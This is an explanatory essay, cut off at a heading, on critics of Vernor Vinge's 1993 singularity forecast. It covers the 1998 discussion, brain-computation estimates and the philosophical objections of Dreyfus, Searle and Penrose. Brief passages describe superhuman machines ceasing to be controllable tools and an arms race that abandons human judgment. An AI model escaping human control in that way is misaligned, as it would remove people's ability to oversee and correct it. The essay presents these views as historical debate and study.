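# Skeptics of Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence, and the debate over amplifying human intelligence

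## What did Vernor Vinge claim in 1993, and what did his critics dispute?

The technological singularity is a forecast that once technology produces minds greater than human ones, those minds will take over invention and change will come faster than people have ever known. The best-known version is by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, including the Hugo-winning novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Vinge presented the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, then set out the argument at length in March 1993 for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored.

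Vinge (1993) opened *The Coming Technological Singularity* with a prediction: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He added that the human era would end shortly after that. Superhuman intelligence means any intellect that clearly exceeds the best human minds across most kinds of thinking. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing. Vinge set no test for superhuman intelligence, which makes his forecast harder to judge.

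Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the change that follows the creation of superhuman intelligence. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word for the accelerating pace of technology in general. Vinge's meaning was narrower. He held that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He chose the word for its use in general relativity, where it marks the place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. Many readers thought it meant that some quantity becomes infinite. In a 1998 reply to his critics, Vinge called this reading probably the label's greatest weakness and denied that he had ever meant it.

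### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so close that one could fairly call the users superhumanly intelligent.
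- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first item on the list is unaided AI, a machine that thinks without human involvement. Vinge contrasted this with intelligence amplification (IA), his term for increasing what people can do intellectually through tools, links between brain and computer, or biology. He considered a scientist at a good workstation a modest case of IA already, and he thought IA was very likely easier to achieve than unaided AI. The most extreme form of IA is the brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the nervous system or writes signals into it.

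The number of routes made Vinge more confident, but they are not fully separate. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in notes from 2003, which accompany the paper in Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, he added that biology also depends on it indirectly. Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and Vinge said he based his date largely on that curve. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine with human-level intelligence before hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many useful operations per second as a human brain. He also expected many false starts with the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only some time after parity.

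The paper's opening sentence predicted the "technological means" to create a superhuman mind within thirty years, or by 2023. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts kept making such promises, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable. The range is a looser commitment than the opening sentence because "surprised" carries no stated probability, but it refers to actually creating a superhuman mind, which is a stronger condition than having the means to do so. It is fairer to hold Vinge to the range, since he offered it expressly to remove an ambiguity.

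### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge's forecast rests on an earlier argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including a better version of itself, which could then do the same. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

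It follows almost from Good's definition that the first machine could design a better one. An explosion also requires that each round of improvement not be so much harder than the last that the added intelligence fails to keep up. The definition doesn't establish this, so someone can accept the argument up to that point and still doubt that progress would run away. The argument also doesn't explain how to build the first machine. Good was clear that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

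Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway but thought any of the four routes could start it, not only a machine. He also thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge had his own reason for expecting the runaway to be fast. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it, but people can run a "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a machine running such simulations much faster still would open a gap between its world and ours as wide as the one between our world and that of the lower animals.

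This is an analogy, as Vinge admitted when he described the event itself, and it relies on thinking speed. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind run faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind. He suggested that even if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, a thousand years of doggy living would probably not add up to one human insight. Vinge believed that most speculation about superhuman minds pictured the weak sort, but that the strong sort was a better guide to what would follow. His argument for a rapid transition fits the weak sort best, because faster thinking explains faster simulation but leaves open how a quick mind becomes a better one.

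A hard takeoff is a transition to superhuman intelligence that takes hours to months, while a soft takeoff takes years to decades. In notes from 2003, Vinge gave a few hundred hours for a hard takeoff and decades, perhaps more than a century, for a soft one. He thought a hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for. His nightmare was an arms race in which two states each run a crash programme for superhuman power and give up all human judgment in the last hours.

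### Three claims that can fail separately

Vinge claimed in 1993 that superhuman intelligence is possible, that it would come within decades, and that the change would be fast once it began. A critic can accept that human-level machines are possible but put them centuries away, or accept Vinge's date but expect a transition so slow that nobody living through it would call it a break. Only denying that superhuman intelligence is possible means rejecting the other two claims as well.

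The possibility of superhuman intelligence is the claim Vinge argued for least. He wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is little doubt that they can build something more intelligent soon afterwards. To support the premise that they can create human equivalence, he mostly pointed to other people's opinions. He named two doubters, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, called their arguments widely respected, and conceded that if either was right there might never be a Singularity. He conceded more than he needed to, because an argument that programs cannot amount to minds counts against unaided AI but not against improving human brains. The conditional itself is also open to doubt, since building a machine that equals people does not guarantee that they can build one that exceeds them. Max More, a philosopher who took part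 in the 1998 discussion, found human-level AI fairly plausible but thought the step beyond it much more remote.

Vinge based his date on the hardware curve and a view about competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He concluded that if the Singularity can happen, it will. This rules out a deliberate decision to stop, so he can treat the timing as an engineering question, but it does not establish how long the engineering will take. A critic of the date can therefore accept the whole hardware trend and deny only that enough computing power produces a mind.

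Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. Critics of this prediction, who think about laboratories, firms and economies, ask what else has to speed up before faster thinking leads to faster change.

Vinge also held that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable to people living before it. One can reject that claim and accept all the others, so the dispute over it is separate.

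### The 1998 discussion

Critics put these points to Vinge directly, mainly in a 1998 discussion organized by Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley. Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to criticize a single idea properly. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), he announced that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them one by one. The debate continued publicly from 6 to 19 September on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would take humanity beyond its biological limits.

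*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) printed its full list of 34 invitees, which matters for judging the commentaries. The thirteen who wrote were the novelists Gregory Benford (also a physicist), David Brin and Damien Broderick; the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More; the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen; Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a self-improving AI; and Hanson, who had included himself on the list. Those who were invited but sent no commentary included Good; the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky; the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose hardware estimates Vinge had used; and Gunther Stent, who had predicted in 1969 that progress was coming to an end. Penrose and Searle, the two opponents Vinge had named in his paper, were not invited.

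Vinge wrote in his reply to Hanson that, in his past conversations, the most frequent criticism had been doubt that anyone could make an artificial mind equal to a human one. These commentators most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He similarly told More that most people he had met found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step from there to superhuman ones, but that this "conservative point of view" had hardly come up in this discussion.

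That is one man's impression from his own conversations, not a count, but it is consistent with who was invited. Hanson had gathered people who already took such futures seriously, so their readiness to grant that human-level machines were possible is weak evidence that they are. Vinge's paper describes a similar gathering. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", and Vinge noted that, as the title suggests, the participants had little time for arguments that nobody could. The strongest doubts about feasibility came from outside this circle, from philosophers, physicists and people who had watched large software projects fail. The doubts inside it, mainly about speed, deserve somewhat more weight than their number suggests, because they came from people inclined to like the idea.

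Hanson did not get the focused argument he wanted. On the second day of the open debate, he said in *Singularity* (1998) that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and he turned to the claims about timing as the central issue. Vinge's answer, which Hanson posted on 16 September and later included in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for another few years, and progress after it would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. This answer replaced the 1993 paper's "will" with "plausible", dropped the years 2005 and 2030, and did not mention speed. Hanson gave up the same day, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but did not count them as part of the concept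 and was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

The complaint is a little hard on Vinge. He had sketched his reason for expecting a rapid transition in his written replies, and he had warned Hanson beforehand that university work might keep him brief. But the complaint is accurate, because on two of the three claims that critics most wanted to test, Vinge gave opinions in the forum and very little argument.

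In the same post, Vinge ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called this a foolish bet. He put a very hard takeoff, arising from finely distributed computer systems, first. Second was no Singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage complexity. IA tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a single organism. This ranking is more useful to the sceptics than anything the invited critics wrote about feasibility, because the best-known advocate of the Singularity thought it more likely not to happen than to happen through IA, which he had called the easier route.

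He had also written the missing sceptical commentary himself. In his reply to More, he asked readers to pretend that it was 2050, that none of this had happened, and that they had to explain why the failure had been obvious all along. His own explanation was that software had not kept pace with hardware. In the 2003 notes, he called this the strongest argument against the possibility of the Singularity and said his original paper had missed it. Vinge's list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

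## Could the date be read off the growth of computing power?

Vinge relied on hardware in 1993 and worried about software later. A hardware forecast needs only three numbers: how many operations per second a brain performs, how many the best computers perform, and how long computers take to double in speed. Dividing the first by the second gives the gap. Multiplying the number of doublings needed to close the gap by the time each one takes gives the wait until hardware parity. A thousandfold gap needs about ten doublings, so at 18 months per doubling the wait is about fifteen years.

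Two of these numbers were easy to find in the 1990s. Manufacturers published the speeds of their machines, and the doubling time had a long record. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives it as two years for decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months by the late 1990s. The brain's speed was hard to find because nobody could measure it.

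### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, got round this by using the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers could already do its job with a computer. About a million fibres connect the retina to the brain, and each carries signals about one patch of the image, mainly about edges and movement. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, or about ten million detections a second.

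Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Ten million detections per second at 100 instructions each come to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that factor and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

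Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction independently, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power to win, a third might have sounded plausible too.

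The step from retina to brain is the weakest, since it assumes that brain tissue does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and arrived at a rough figure of 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. But he didn't think counting signals was a useful measure, because only the final result matters and a brain may do a great deal of work to reach it.

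Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power had changed over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. The last change alone raised the estimate tenfold without any new discovery about what the brain does.

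The date moved much less. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to meet the smaller requirement by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to meet the larger one by about 2030. Computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected, which made up for the higher target. The main strength of the method is that, when speed doubles every year, an estimate ten times too low makes the predicted date only a little over three years too early.

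The choice of machine matters more. Moravec's brain estimate of 100 million MIPS gives a date around 2008 for supercomputers and one in the 2020s for $1,000 computers. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of that figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use machines costing tens of millions of dollars for a job that any person could do. He therefore dated the arrival of humanlike machines by the $1,000 computer, which he thought would reach the figure before 2030. Twenty years earlier, Moravec's essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* had concluded that a determined effort could close a millionfold gap in ten years.

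Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower figure and calculated an upper one from the brain's neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each (a synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another), 100 signals a second per synapse, and five bits per signal. The product is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether their speed doubled every 12 months or every 18.

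So a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moved the predicted date of parity by only ten to fifteen years. Bostrom thought that past growth was of little use for predicting more than about fifteen years ahead, and that beyond that point a forecaster would have to ask what was physically feasible.

### The disagreement at Thinking Machines

The people who met at Thinking Machines in August 1992 disagreed by far more than a factor of a thousand about how much raw computing power a brain has. Vinge's 1993 paper, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes three views. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted an earlier estimate of Moravec's that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally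 believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

That last group had some published work to point to. Vinge cited a 1989 paper by Michael Conrad and colleagues on artificial brains, and a 1991 model by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues in which the protein scaffolding inside each neuron does computing of its own. If something like this is right, treating a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs leaves out most of the work. (Penrose's doubts about machine minds are a separate matter, and more computing power would not answer them.)

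The table shows what the two minority views imply if computer speed keeps doubling at a steady rate from 1992.

| Gap in 1992 | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three orders of magnitude | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| Ten orders of magnitude | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by three orders of magnitude in about fifteen years and by ten in about fifty. The majority's estimate of ten to forty years meant a date between 2002 and 2032. At the same growth rate, it implied that computers had to become between a hundred and a hundred million times more powerful, so it was not much more precise than the two minorities' estimates combined.

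Vinge's range ended in 2030, 38 years after 1992. At 18 months each, that allows about 25 doublings, enough to close a roughly 40-million-fold gap but with no time left to write the software. His range therefore depends on the second minority's ten-order estimate being wrong, or on faster growth. He acknowledged that if the estimate was right, "we might never see a Singularity".

That conclusion is stronger than the table supports, since the table gives a delay of fifty years, not a permanent one. Vinge reasoned that the growth of hardware depends partly on machines, because people need more automation to design chips as they become more complicated. If computers stay far less powerful than the brain, that automation may never be good enough. In that case, he expected hardware to begin leveling off in the early 2000s. There would be very powerful computers and something like a golden age,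 but nothing would "wake up", and progress would end.

This is a good objection to the whole method, because it means that one cannot simply assume the doubling time. But the levelling off did not come when Vinge said it would. Bostrom added in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is a doubling roughly every 13 months from the 1997 record. This counts against the scenario that Vinge attached to the ten-order gap, but not directly against the gap itself, since engineers might have kept improving chips without much help from intelligent machines.

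### Was computing just the trend of the moment?

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, doubted that anyone should be extrapolating this curve. He thought that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the most exciting. Forecasters had once plotted population growth, which seemed for a time to follow a law of its own and then slowed. They turned to energy consumption, which also slowed, and then to expansion into space. By 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

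The joke is about extending a curve without asking what produces it. How people choose the curve is a more interesting problem. If they pick trends because they have recently grown fast, those trends will tend to fall short of expectations, even if each one looks solid on its own. Forty years of steady growth in computing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since population and energy also had long records of growth.

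Vinge accepted the general observation, but replied that computing still deserved special attention because powerful computation was plausibly connected to the creation of superhuman intelligence. Nobody had a comparable reason to think that more people or more electricity would produce a greater mind. That is a fair reason to watch computers, but it does not show that their growth will continue, which was Chislenko's other objection. It also leaves open how much intelligence a given amount of computing would produce. Chislenko suggested that a million times more speed might only produce "very fast insects".

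Chislenko was at most partly right about the growth itself. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2020, which implies a doubling roughly every 17 months since Blue Gene/L, compared with every 13 months before. Some of that growth came from higher spending. Fugaku cost about $1 billion including development, while the American machine that Bostrom had described as on order in 1998 cost $85 million. But although growth has slowed, it has not peaked in the way that the space programme did.

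### Later estimates of the brain

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough later attempt to estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. It is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

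Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on the brain's signalling. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, with neurons firing 0.1 to 1 times a second. Synapses therefore receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling would probably not add much. Bostrom's upper figure is at the top of this range largely because he assumed neurons fire a hundred times a second.

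Carlsmith also revisited Moravec's estimate for the retina and found that it omitted some of what the retina does. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, adapt to different lighting, and signal when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated these figures as weak evidence because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

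He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These are one person's judgments, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. Still, his central figure is only ten times Moravec's, although he reached it mainly by a different method.

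By these estimates, computers have probably already matched the brain's computing power. Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure by October 2005, within the period Bostrom had calculated. By 2020 Fugaku was 400 times faster than Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and four times faster than Bostrom's upper figure. A single graphics processor, the V100, could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, so Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware was also on track. The machines of 2025 and 2026 are even faster.

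The ten-order minority could still disagree. Moravec put the supercomputers of 1990 at about a billion calculations per second, and ten orders of magnitude above that is 10¹⁹, about 25 times what Fugaku could manage. Bostrom's 2005 postscript gave a similar figure, 2 × 10¹⁹, for simulating a whole brain at the level of detail that the Blue Brain project in Switzerland had planned for a small piece of cortex. But matching what neurons do may not require simulating them in such detail, and Carlsmith's estimates make it fairly unlikely that a machine would need nearly that much computing power.

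### Why parity does not give a date

Parity is hard to define with a single number. Carlsmith compared the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks would be enough to cross the river, but the steel bridge does not contain any particular number of them, and a better design might use fewer. Similarly, a figure for the brain is at most an estimate of how much computing power would be enough with the right program, and a cleverer program might need less. Vinge had also noted, though he thought it far-fetched, that a slower computer might run a human-equivalent mind at less than human speed. For both reasons, the date of parity is not a firm earliest date for such a mind.

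A computer's performance also depends on its memory and how fast it moves data, not just on its operations per second, because a processor sits idle when it has nothing to work on. Carlsmith mentioned a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. In 1992, on a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting one of his robot programs onto a company machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

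A more serious difficulty is that producing a program takes much more computing than running it. Modern AI systems learn from examples or practice, which means running them over and over while adjusting them. Carlsmith's example, an image classifier, used about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but had taken about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes 45 years to grow by a factor of a billion, although a developer can also make up the difference by using more machines for longer. The ratio differs from one system to another, and nobody in 1993 could have known what it would be for a human-level mind, though in 1998 Moravec did expect large computers at the factory to do the learning and smaller ones in the robots to run copies of the result.

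Training also gives the hardware forecasters a better argument than they had at the time, because it turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Moravec had claimed that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He argued that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the level of an insect. Once their power began to double yearly, he said, machines started to read text and recognize speech.

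Hanson objected that vision, speech and chess were the very fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they expected computer speed to limit progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and he said Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to solve those. He also asked whether, if speed was what mattered, it would be best to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec responded with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers on ordinary computers reached human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers on supercomputers had powerful enough hardware by year 14. But a lot of progress depends on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in the time.

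That reply is a large concession, because it makes the date depend on how many people are trying things and how lucky they are, which the hardware curve does not measure. Bostrom's forecast had the same gap. His date of 2012 for understanding the brain well enough to imitate it came from what he called "a wild guess" of fifteen years. His later paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans* said that the software problem was harder to analyse rigorously than the hardware one.

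When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure, one of the lower estimates, in 2005, Bostrom noted that there seemed to have been no recent dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. In 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

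## Is there something about minds that programs cannot reproduce?

The hardware forecasts assumed that some program can match a human mind and that somebody will find it. Three objections to this were already well known when Vinge wrote in 1993. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on things nobody can write down as rules. John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to understand anything, and Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see truths no program can reach. Vinge's forecast is about machines outthinking people, so these objections do not threaten it equally. An objection that is compatible with machines performing that well does not count against the forecast, though it may matter for other reasons.

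### Skill, common sense and the body

Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticized AI research since the 1960s. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) was the third edition of his main book on the subject. He attacked programs that stored facts as statements and used explicit rules to draw conclusions from them.

Dreyfus's argument begins with how people learn a skill. A beginning driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. After thousands of similar cases, he argues, an expert no longer follows the rules and simply sees what to do. If a programmer asks the expert for the rules, the expert can only recite the ones beginners use.

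Dreyfus also argued that rules alone cannot determine what is relevant. Every rule has exceptions, so somebody has to judge whether the present case is one of them. If another rule makes that judgment, it has exceptions too, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they already have a sense of what matters, which comes from having a body, wanting things and growing up among other people. He called this sense the background. He considered it know-how rather than a collection of facts, so he did not believe that adding more facts would ever capture it. He therefore expected little of Cyc, computer scientist Douglas Lenat's project, begun in 1984, to enter common sense into a computer one statement at a time. He expected programs to do well in closed domains such as games, where the rules determine what is relevant, and badly everywhere else.

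This objection is about performance. If it holds for every kind of program, no program will reach the human level, let alone exceed it.

Alan Turing had answered an early form of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can follow deliberately, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does whether or not the person knows them. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour, and a machine needs only the laws. The programmers of a neural network, for example, write a rule for adjusting the strengths of its connections, and never have to state what a chair is or when a promise stops being binding.

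Dreyfus anticipated this. In the 1992 edition he accepted that networks might work without explicit rules, but argued that a network would generalize from examples as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Otherwise it would generalize from similarities that people don't care about. This argument is weaker than his case against rules because it is a guess about what learning requires, but researchers can test it on later machines.

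The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more technical version of the worry about relevance. His "frame problem" is how to work out which of one's beliefs a new event affects, and solving it in general takes an impractical amount of computing. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) noted that Fodor did not claim people always solve this problem exactly. Guerzhoy therefore took the argument to show only that human-level thinking *may* be intractable. The same reply applies to Dreyfus's regress, because people often misjudge what is relevant, and a machine could surpass them by misjudging it less often.

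### The Chinese Room

Searle, a colleague of Dreyfus at Berkeley, published his argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room while people outside pass him questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He uses a rule book in English to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

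The usual reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, much as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle responded that if he memorized the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply counter that a man who carried out such a program in his head might be hosting a second mind whose thoughts he does not share. Others suggested having the program simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that simulating a thing does not produce its effects, just as a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet.

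Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle is right, but Vinge's forecast does not depend on the answer. Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the machine converses perfectly, and his argument would be the same if its answers were better than any person could give. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require understanding either, because a room that manipulated symbols without understanding them would still set it off if it produced superior chip designs.

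Searle's 1999 dispute with the inventor Ray Kurzweil shows how easily people on both sides can miss this. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had predicted that computers would match the brain and that people would come to believe them when they claimed to be conscious. Searle, reviewing the book for *The New York Review of Books*, accepted that computers would keep getting faster but denied that this brought them any closer to consciousness. In a new version of his Chinese room, a man who knows no chess receives symbols that stand for positions and hands back symbols that people outside read as moves. Searle argued that Deep Blue was in the same situation, so it had not played chess in the sense that matters to a human player. Kurzweil replied that he was not relying on speed alone, because he also expected engineers to study the brain in detail and reproduce its methods.

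Searle may well have been right that Deep Blue did not understand chess, but it still beat Kasparov. That result matters more than the machine's understanding if the question is whether machines will outthink people. Understanding matters if one wants to know whether a machine can suffer, or whether a copy of someone's brain would still be that person.

Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine and allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think, so he did not believe that only living things could have minds. He objected to the idea that the right program is enough to produce a mind, whatever it runs on.

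### Gödel's theorem

Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that there is a limit to what a machine can do. He began with a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of axioms and rules is consistent, rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and explicit enough for a machine to check its proofs, then some true statement of arithmetic cannot be proved from them.

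In the 1994 book Penrose put this in terms of computations that never stop. Some are easy to recognize, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even ones. Suppose that A is a procedure containing every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. The steps are as follows:

1. List all the computations that act on a single number, and write C_q(n) for the q-th of them acting on the number n.
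2. Given q and n, A stops only if it has established that C_q(n) never stops. Assume that A is sound, meaning that it never makes a mistake about this.
3. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) then depends only on n, so it must appear somewhere in the list, say in place k. That means A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
4. Now let n be k, so that A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k). If it stopped, A would have established that C_k(k) never stops, which is a contradiction. So it never stops, and A can never establish this.

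Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and see that C_k(k) never stops, which A cannot determine. Penrose concluded that human mathematicians do not use a procedure they could know to be sound. He thought the best explanation was that understanding involves a physical process no computer can imitate. Later, he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff looked for this process in the protein scaffolding inside neurons. The minority at Thinking Machines who thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain had suspected that a great deal of ordinary computing happens there.

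The mathematics in these steps is correct, and critics mostly attack what Penrose concluded from it. The argument does not rule out that mathematicians use a procedure that is not quite sound. They do make mistakes, even about whole systems, as when Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that seemed secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Mathematicians might also use a sound procedure without being able to recognize it as sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in a 1994 review, noting that a program that could reproduce a mathematician's abilities might be too long and complicated for anyone to grasp. Turing had answered the general objection in a 1947 lecture, where he said that the theorems rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent but do not apply to one that is allowed to make mistakes.

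Even if Penrose is right about people, his argument doesn't rule out a program surpassing them at mathematics. The statement that a particular program cannot prove is an odd one built from the program's own code, and mathematicians spend their time on other things. A program could be unable to prove that statement and still prove far more of the theorems they care about than any person. There is already some evidence of machines doing original mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network that stays in one piece when any single link is cut, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. This is the company's own account. If it is correct, it doesn't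 refute Penrose, because no theorem prevents a computer from finding any particular proof, but it makes his limit less relevant to whether machines will outdo mathematicians.

### If programs are not enough

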